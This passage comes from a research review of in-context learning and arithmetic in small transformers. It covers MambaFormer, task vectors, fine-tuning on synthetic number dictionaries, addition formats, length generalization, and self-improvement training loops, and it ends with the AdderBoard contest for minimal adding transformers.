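Park and colleagues combined the two designs in MambaFormer. It begins with a Mamba block, which removes the need to label each position with its number, and then alternates attention and Mamba blocks. It learned parity as quickly as Mamba and retrieved vectors about as well as a transformer. On the other tasks, it did roughly as well as the better of the two.

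MambaFormer had mixed results on two tests with artificial languages. On RegBench, where the model must infer the rules of a random formal language, it reached 99.8% accuracy after 15 passes through the training data, against 92.6% for the transformer and 69.4% for Mamba. On GINC, MambaFormer scored 79.6%, below both the transformer (84.2%) and Mamba (87.1%), although the margins of error overlap. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, did best on GINC with 96.4%. Transformers usually do better than LSTMs on real language, so GINC scores may be a poor predictor of how well models handle it.

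Other researchers have also found that Mamba can learn in context. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, found that it performed nearly as well as transformers on simple functions and language tasks. *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (2025) proves that a simplified Mamba can learn functions that depend on a single combination of the inputs, and that it needs about as many examples as a transformer.

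Some large language models are also hybrids, such as Jamba, which the company AI21 released in 2024. This is only weak evidence of MambaFormer's influence, because the original Mamba paper had already tested alternating Mamba with attention, though with little benefit. Park and colleagues cautioned that their comparison might turn out differently for larger models and real language.

### Task vectors

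Whether a model uses attention or a fixed memory, it must represent the task that the examples define. In 2023 Hendel and colleagues found that pretrained language models often hold this information in a single activation, called a task vector. If a researcher copies this vector into the model while it processes a prompt with no examples, the model still performs the task.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, looked for the same thing in small transformers trained from scratch. They copied the activation at an example's output into a prompt that contained only a placeholder and a new input. A three-layer model given this prompt had a mean squared error of about 0.25 on six-dimensional regression, compared with 1.2 for guessing. The activation held much, but not all, of the information about w.

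Clear task vectors formed only when the training prompts began with the placeholder and had no extra token between input and output. The vectors were clearest around the point where further examples stopped reducing the error. Deeper models tended to spread the information over several layers.

Yang and colleagues therefore added a second term to the training loss that measures the model's error when it has only the task vector and a new input. In an eight-layer model, such predictions went from little better than guessing to about as accurate as those made with a full prompt, as long as the vector was not in an early layer. Accuracy stayed about the same on ordinary prompts but improved on unfamiliar ones, such as those in which the rule changed partway through the examples, though the improvement was slight for linear regression.

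*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. An earlier experiment by the Madison group is consistent with this conjecture. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024), Xiong, Cai and colleagues gave language models prompts that mixed examples of several tasks. When a prompt mixed two tasks, the task vector lay roughly on the line between the vectors for each task alone.

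When a prompt mixed examples of several tasks, the models divided their predictions among the tasks' answers. After examples of addition with answers in digits, English, French and Spanish, Llama-3 70B gave one correct form of the answer to "91 + 83" a probability of 0.52, and the other three between 0.11 and 0.22. A small GPT-2 model, given equal numbers of examples from two tasks, gave each task's answer a probability of about one half, even though each of its training prompts had contained only one task.

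Xiong and colleagues describe this as performing several tasks at once, but it may only reflect uncertainty about which task comes next. Once the model produces the first token of an answer, it usually continues with a single task. Artificially mixing task vectors only partly reproduced the effect, because the model then gave more probability to irrelevant answers.

### From artificial retrieval to real documents

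The group's most direct test of whether artificial tasks are useful for real ones was to fine-tune language models, that is, to train pretrained models further on a small dataset. Language models often miss information in the middle of a long prompt. In *From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks*, Xiong, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2024) tried to correct this by fine-tuning models on prompts made almost entirely of numbers. Each prompt contained dozens of small dictionaries, such as {122: 765, 4548: 1475}, and the model had to find the value for a given key. They used 350 such prompts for Mistral 7B. GPT-3.5 Turbo could already do this task, so they trained it on 150 prompts of a harder version in which each key consisted of several numbers.

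They then gave the models questions with 20 real documents, only one of which contained the answer. When the answer was in the tenth document, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy improved by 10.5%. Mistral became better at finding answers near the end. Both did better than versions fine-tuned on the document questions themselves. The researchers tested only 200 questions at each position, so small differences could be due to chance. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points.

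Fine-tuning on numbers also did little harm to Mistral's general abilities. The table compares it with fine-tuning on three other datasets for training models on long prompts. MMLU covers many academic subjects, while TriviaQA and NQ-Open test factual knowledge.

| Fine-tuning data | MMLU | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.42% | 47.63% | 11.61% |
| Number dictionaries | 53.44% | 47.74% | 11.98% |
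| MultidocQA | 53.19% | 45.20% | 8.69% |
| IN2 | 53.49% | 45.44% | 9.80% |
| Needle-in-a-haystack | 52.83% | 41.30% | 4.88% |

Xiong and colleagues suggest that the other datasets encourage models to make things up because, unlike the artificial number dictionaries, they contain unfamiliar facts. But some of the other datasets produced better results on the long-prompt tests, so the main advantage of the dictionaries is that they have fewer side effects.

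The benefit also depended on the other documents being irrelevant. Fine-tuning on the dictionaries brought no significant improvement when a search system had chosen those documents for their relevance to the question. This is a serious limitation, because that is usually how people use a language model with a search engine. Both models date from 2023, and the main version of Mistral could attend to only about 4,000 tokens at a time. The experiment shows that a skill learned from artificial data can transfer to real text, but it doesn't show that current models would gain from the same training.

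## Arithmetic: data format, longer problems and self-improvement

The dictionary experiment changed only the model's training data. The group had already taken this approach to arithmetic in 2023, when Lee and colleagues tested how the way a sum is written affects a small transformer's ability to learn it. Arithmetic itself was not the goal, since a language model can easily use a calculator, as they note in the published version of the paper.

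### Four ways to write a sum

The researchers trained a 10.6-million-parameter model from scratch to add numbers of up to three digits. They used four formats, shown here for 128 + 367.

| Format | What the model writes | Tokens per example | Examples needed for perfect addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 495 | 13 | Not reached (87% accuracy with 10,000) |
| Reverse | 594 | 15 | From 2,500 to over 4,000, depending on the experiment |
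| Simplified scratchpad | The digit and carry for each column, then 495 | 64 | 2,000 |
| Detailed scratchpad | Every step of the calculation, then 495 | 281 | 1,000 |

In the plain format, the model has to write the 4 first, although that digit can depend on all the others. For example, 132 + 367 is 499, but 133 + 367 is 500, so changing the last digit of one number changes the first digit of the answer. The reverse format starts with the least significant digit:

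1. 8 + 7 = 15, so the model writes 5 and the carry is 1.
2. 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, so it writes 9 and the carry is 0.
3. 1 + 3 + 0 = 4, so it writes 4.

Each step needs only two digits and a carry. The model doesn't write the carry down, but can work it out from the digits already there. For example, if 8 + 7 produced a 5, the sum must have passed 10, so the carry is 1.

Lee and colleagues checked whether trained models work this way by replacing the first two digits of an answer with random wrong ones and asking for the third. The reverse model got the third digit right 81% of the time, while the plain model did so only half the time. The reverse model was never off by more than one, as expected from a model that adds the operands' digits correctly but sometimes gets the carry wrong.

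The scratchpads, a form of chain of thought, reduce the number of examples needed. But each example is much longer, so the reverse format needs the fewest training tokens overall. When the researchers filled the simplified scratchpad with random digits and carries, the model needed more examples but still learned to add perfectly. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that the model used the steps in its scratchpad.

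Accuracy also improved when the researchers included more short numbers in the training sums and balanced the number of carries. If both numbers are picked at random from 0 to 999, only about one pair in 10,000 consists of two one-digit numbers.

Reversal helped less consistently in pretrained models. The table shows the accuracy of Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model they tested, after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples.

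| Format | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 34% | 84.8% |
| Reverse | 80.9% | 66.0% |
| Simplified scratchpad | 88.7% | 15.4% |
| Detailed scratchpad | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Lee and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had to unlearn the usual way of writing subtraction. Reversing the answer is not a general method for teaching arithmetic to large models. It also helped little with multiplication in the small model.

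Most of these formats came from earlier work. Nye and colleagues introduced scratchpads for language models in 2021, and Zhou and colleagues wrote out arithmetic algorithms step by step in prompts in 2022. Sutskever and colleagues found in 2014 that an older kind of network translated better when they reversed the source sentence. Lee and colleagues contributed a controlled comparison of the formats, in models that had learned nothing else, and do not claim that the types of data are original.

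### The addition table as a matrix

In the reverse format, the model suddenly goes from being unable to add to adding perfectly, somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 training examples. Lee and colleagues looked for an explanation in matrix completion, since the training examples amount to a partly filled addition table.

Consider a table with i + j in row i and column j. It is the sum of two simpler tables, one with i everywhere in row i and one with j everywhere in column j. Each of these has rank 1, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row, and the addition table has rank 2. In any table of rank 2, every 3 × 3 block has a determinant of zero. Suppose one entry of a block is missing:

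| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **2** | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **3** | 4 | 5 | x |

The determinant is 6 − x, so x must be 6. This calculation uses the rank of the table but no knowledge of addition. Each new entry may complete another block, so the process fills in the whole table if it starts with enough entries and stops early otherwise. This is why matrix completion tends to either succeed or fail outright.

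The table for two-digit addition has 10,000 entries, but 396 numbers are enough to specify a rank-2 table of that size. Randomly chosen entries are partly redundant, so completing the table takes more than 396 of them in practice. A standard completion algorithm began to succeed at about 1,500 entries, and so did the transformer when Lee and colleagues trained it on the same sums.

However, the transformer can add numbers that never appeared in its training data, which matrix completion cannot do. If a whole row is missing, no algorithm can recover it from the rank alone. When the researchers removed 500 of the roughly 1,000 possible numbers from the training data, the reverse model still added those numbers perfectly. A completion algorithm treats 128 only as a row label, but the transformer receives it as the digits 1, 2 and 8, which appear in other training numbers. But when no number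 in training ended in 5, accuracy on numbers ending in 5 fell to 66%.

Longer sums are also a problem for the analogy with matrix completion. The table for ten-digit addition has ten billion rows, so completing it would take billions of examples. The transformer needed roughly as many examples for ten digits as for five, provided it used the reverse format or a scratchpad. Matrix completion may help explain why the model learns short sums so suddenly, but it is a poor description of how the model adds.

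### Unfamiliar lengths

The 2023 models failed completely at length generalization, which means succeeding on inputs longer than any in the training data. A reverse model trained on one-digit and three-digit sums could not add four-digit numbers, or even two-digit ones. A plain model trained on numbers of up to seven digits could not add eight-digit numbers.

The detailed scratchpad makes the failure easier to see. Given 8465 + 3541, a model trained on numbers of up to three digits dropped a digit from each number and then correctly added 846 and 351. When the researchers supplied every step, so that the model only had to copy out the answer, 12006, it wrote 1206. Lee and colleagues concluded that the model learns an accurate mapping for the lengths it has seen, but not the algorithm for addition.

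Teaching a model to add numbers one digit longer was fairly easy, though, when it had correct answers to learn from. A model that used the reverse format or a scratchpad needed between 1,000 and 5,000 examples of the new length. In the plain format, the number of examples needed kept growing with length. A short program can supply the answers for addition, but nobody has the answers to many harder problems.

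### Training on the model's own answers

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) let the model produce these answers itself. Their method works because a model can often solve problems slightly harder than those it was trained on.

1. Train the model on easy problems with correct answers.
2. Generate slightly harder problems and record the model's answers.
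3. If necessary, filter out answers that are likely to be wrong.
4. Continue training on the original data and all the model's answers so far, with the newest making up half of what it sees.
5. Increase the difficulty and return to step 2.

Lee and colleagues credit two earlier methods, STaR (2022) and ReST (2023), for the self-training loop. They also note that Zhang and Parkes used self-training in 2023 to extend addition from six digits to 24. Lee's team wanted to know how far self-training could take an ordinary transformer, without the architectural changes other researchers had tried, such as looping. Their model had 14 million parameters and no labels for the position of each token.

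| Task | Initial training | Result | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse addition | 1 to 16 digits | Nearly perfect up to 100 digits | None |
| Copying or reversing a string | 1 to 10 characters | Over 120 characters | None |
| Forward addition | 1 to 10 digits | Over 98% accuracy up to 70 digits | Length |
| Multiplication | Up to 5 × 5 digits | Nearly perfect up to 9 × 9 digits | Length and voting |
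| Mazes | Up to 9 hops | About 30 hops | Voting |

For reverse addition, the model started with two million correct examples. Each round then added 50,000 sums one digit longer than before, paired with the model's own answers. This version of the task reverses the two numbers as well as the answer, whereas the 2023 version reversed only the answer.

Forward addition, which uses the usual order of digits, collapsed within ten rounds without a filter. The wrong answers were often too short because the model had left out digits. The sum of two n-digit numbers always has n or n + 1 digits, so a much shorter answer must be wrong. The length filter therefore removed any answer more than two digits shorter than the longest in its batch. This was enough to keep the process going for 60 rounds.

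Multiplication needed a stronger filter, even though the model wrote out its intermediate steps. The researchers trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four of them produced it. When multiplying five-digit by six-digit numbers, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. Voting works because models that make mistakes independently seldom make the same one. However, it takes a lot of computation, since it means training five models and discarding many of their answers.

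In the mazes, the model had to find the shortest path between two points, where a hop is a move from one point to the next. A path is easy to check, so the researchers also tried filtering with a program that verified every move. Voting among three models worked about as well.

### How errors accumulate

Going from 16 digits to 100 takes 84 rounds at one digit per round. If each round multiplied accuracy by 0.99, only 43% of the answers would be right at the end. Lee and colleagues call this kind of collapse an error avalanche, in which wrong answers in one round make the model worse at the next length, so it produces more wrong answers there.

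They added artificial errors to a model's reverse addition data to find out how many the model could tolerate. Accuracy held up until the share of errors passed a threshold, which was higher after 20 rounds than after five. Errors that resembled the model's own, such as missing digits or digits off by one, did more harm than random answers.

The model also memorised its mistakes, and its accuracy on sums it had once answered wrongly fell further as training continued. It could still learn sums of the next length, apparently because it treated a small number of wrong answers as exceptions.

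Models also became better at extrapolating as the rounds went on, so the researchers could add several lengths at once. This cut the number of rounds needed to reach multiplication of two 10-digit numbers from 41 to 19. But they chose the new lengths by measuring accuracy against the correct answers, which would not be available in a real application.

On reverse addition, pretrained Llama models with one and three billion parameters reached longer sums in fewer rounds than the small model, and the larger Llama model did best. This is encouraging, but reverse addition is an artificial task whose difficulty is easy to measure. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a comparable measure for most problems in mathematics or ordinary language.

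### Composed labels

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, had much less success with this method. They trained a transformer of almost the same size and design on forward addition of three- to seven-digit numbers. When it learned from its own unfiltered answers to longer sums, its accuracy stayed at zero for every length above seven.

They then made the comparison fairer by adopting Lee and colleagues' length filter and one-digit steps, and by starting with models that could already add eight-digit numbers. These models learned to add nine-digit numbers in the first round but got no further in the remaining 15. From ten digits on, most of their answers were wrong but had the right length, so the filter did not catch them.

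Their alternative is to build the answer to a long sum from the answers to shorter ones. To add 1133 and 2244, the model solves 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77, and a program joins the results to make 3377. This fails when there is a carry from one part to the next. For 1160 + 2245, joining 33 and 105 gives 33105 instead of 3405, so the researchers left such sums out of the training data. Trained on the joined answers, the same starting models achieved at least 97% accuracy at every length up to 23 digits, the longest tested. They could also solve sums with a carry between parts, probably because they had seen carries elsewhere.

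Shin and colleagues' experiment shows that the length filter works only if the starting model already generalises well enough, and there is no obvious way to know this in advance. It does not refute the earlier result, because Lee and colleagues started with up to ten digits and two million examples, while Shin and colleagues started with up to seven digits and 250,000 examples. It also does not apply to reverse addition, which needed no filter.

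Composed labels require someone to know how to divide the problem and when the rule for joining the parts fails. Without the filter for carries, over 80% of the labels were wrong by the last round. Shin and colleagues also used the approach outside arithmetic, to teach a language model to chain text-processing commands. The model reached between 83% and 94% accuracy on chains of two to six commands, compared with at most 11% when it learned from its own complete answers.

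### Why small steps help

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, analysed a version of self-improvement in which a verifier accepts only correct answers. A better model gets more answers accepted, so it has more data to learn from in the next round. Leaving out some small corrections, they prove that with high probability

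accuracy after a round ≥ 1 − k/√(accuracy before it)

where k shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of questions per round, n, grows. Suppose k is 0.2. A model that starts at 30% accuracy is then guaranteed about 63% after one round, 75% after two and 77% after three, where the guarantee levels off. A model that starts at 4% is guaranteed nothing. With four times as many questions, k falls to 0.1 and the ceiling rises to about 89%.

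This helps explain why the difficulty should increase in small steps. If the new problems are too hard, too few answers pass the verifier to sustain progress, but if they are barely harder than the old ones, a curriculum has little advantage over a fixed mixture. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen3-8B. On one set of addition and subtraction problems, a curriculum that partly separated the easy, medium and hard questions beat a fixed mixture by 17.1 percentage points, while one that separated them completely beat it by 10.6.

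The number of questions mattered too. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three rounds with 2,400 questions each raised the model's accuracy from 27.5% to 30.7%. With 600 questions per round, it fell to 23.5%.

The theory accounts for the benefit of gradual steps in the Madison experiments, but not for error avalanches, because answers were not checked for correctness before they became training data, except in the maze test with a verifier. An error could enter the training data if it had the right length or if four of the five models shared it.

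### Reverse addition as a standard test

Reverse addition has since become a common test of length generalization. Lee and colleagues list five papers by other groups that used it in 2023 and 2024, including work by Shen, Cho, McLeish and their colleagues on extending transformers to longer sums. Zhou and colleagues suggested that it is easier than forward addition because each step needs only a fixed amount of the input, so a transformer can do it with a short program of a kind it can readily carry out. The details of the format vary between papers, including the Madison group's own, so their results for "reverse addition" may not be comparable.

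Papailiopoulos set up AdderBoard, a public contest, in 2026 after his experiment with coding agents. The goal is still to build the smallest transformer that can add ten-digit numbers, now tested on 10,000 random pairs. The transformer must use attention and generate its answer one token at a time. The surrounding code must be general enough to run other models, so that it cannot carry digits for the transformer. Reversing the digits is allowed.

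The contest ranks trained models separately from models whose weights people set by hand. Both of the coding agents' models were trained. By April 2026, the record for trained models had fallen from Codex's 1,644 parameters to 62. The record for hand-coded models was 10, and both record models got every test sum right. These counts exclude fixed position encodings, which some entries use to line up matching digits, and count a weight once even if the model uses it in several places.

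Papailiopoulos says the gap between the records exists because hand-coded weights don't have to be ones that training can find. The same distinction between what a transformer can represent and what it can learn applies to the looped computer. But the gap may also reflect how much effort people have put into training so far. Several entrants found that accuracy dropped sharply below about 800 parameters, which looked like a natural limit until others successfully trained models less than a tenth of that size.
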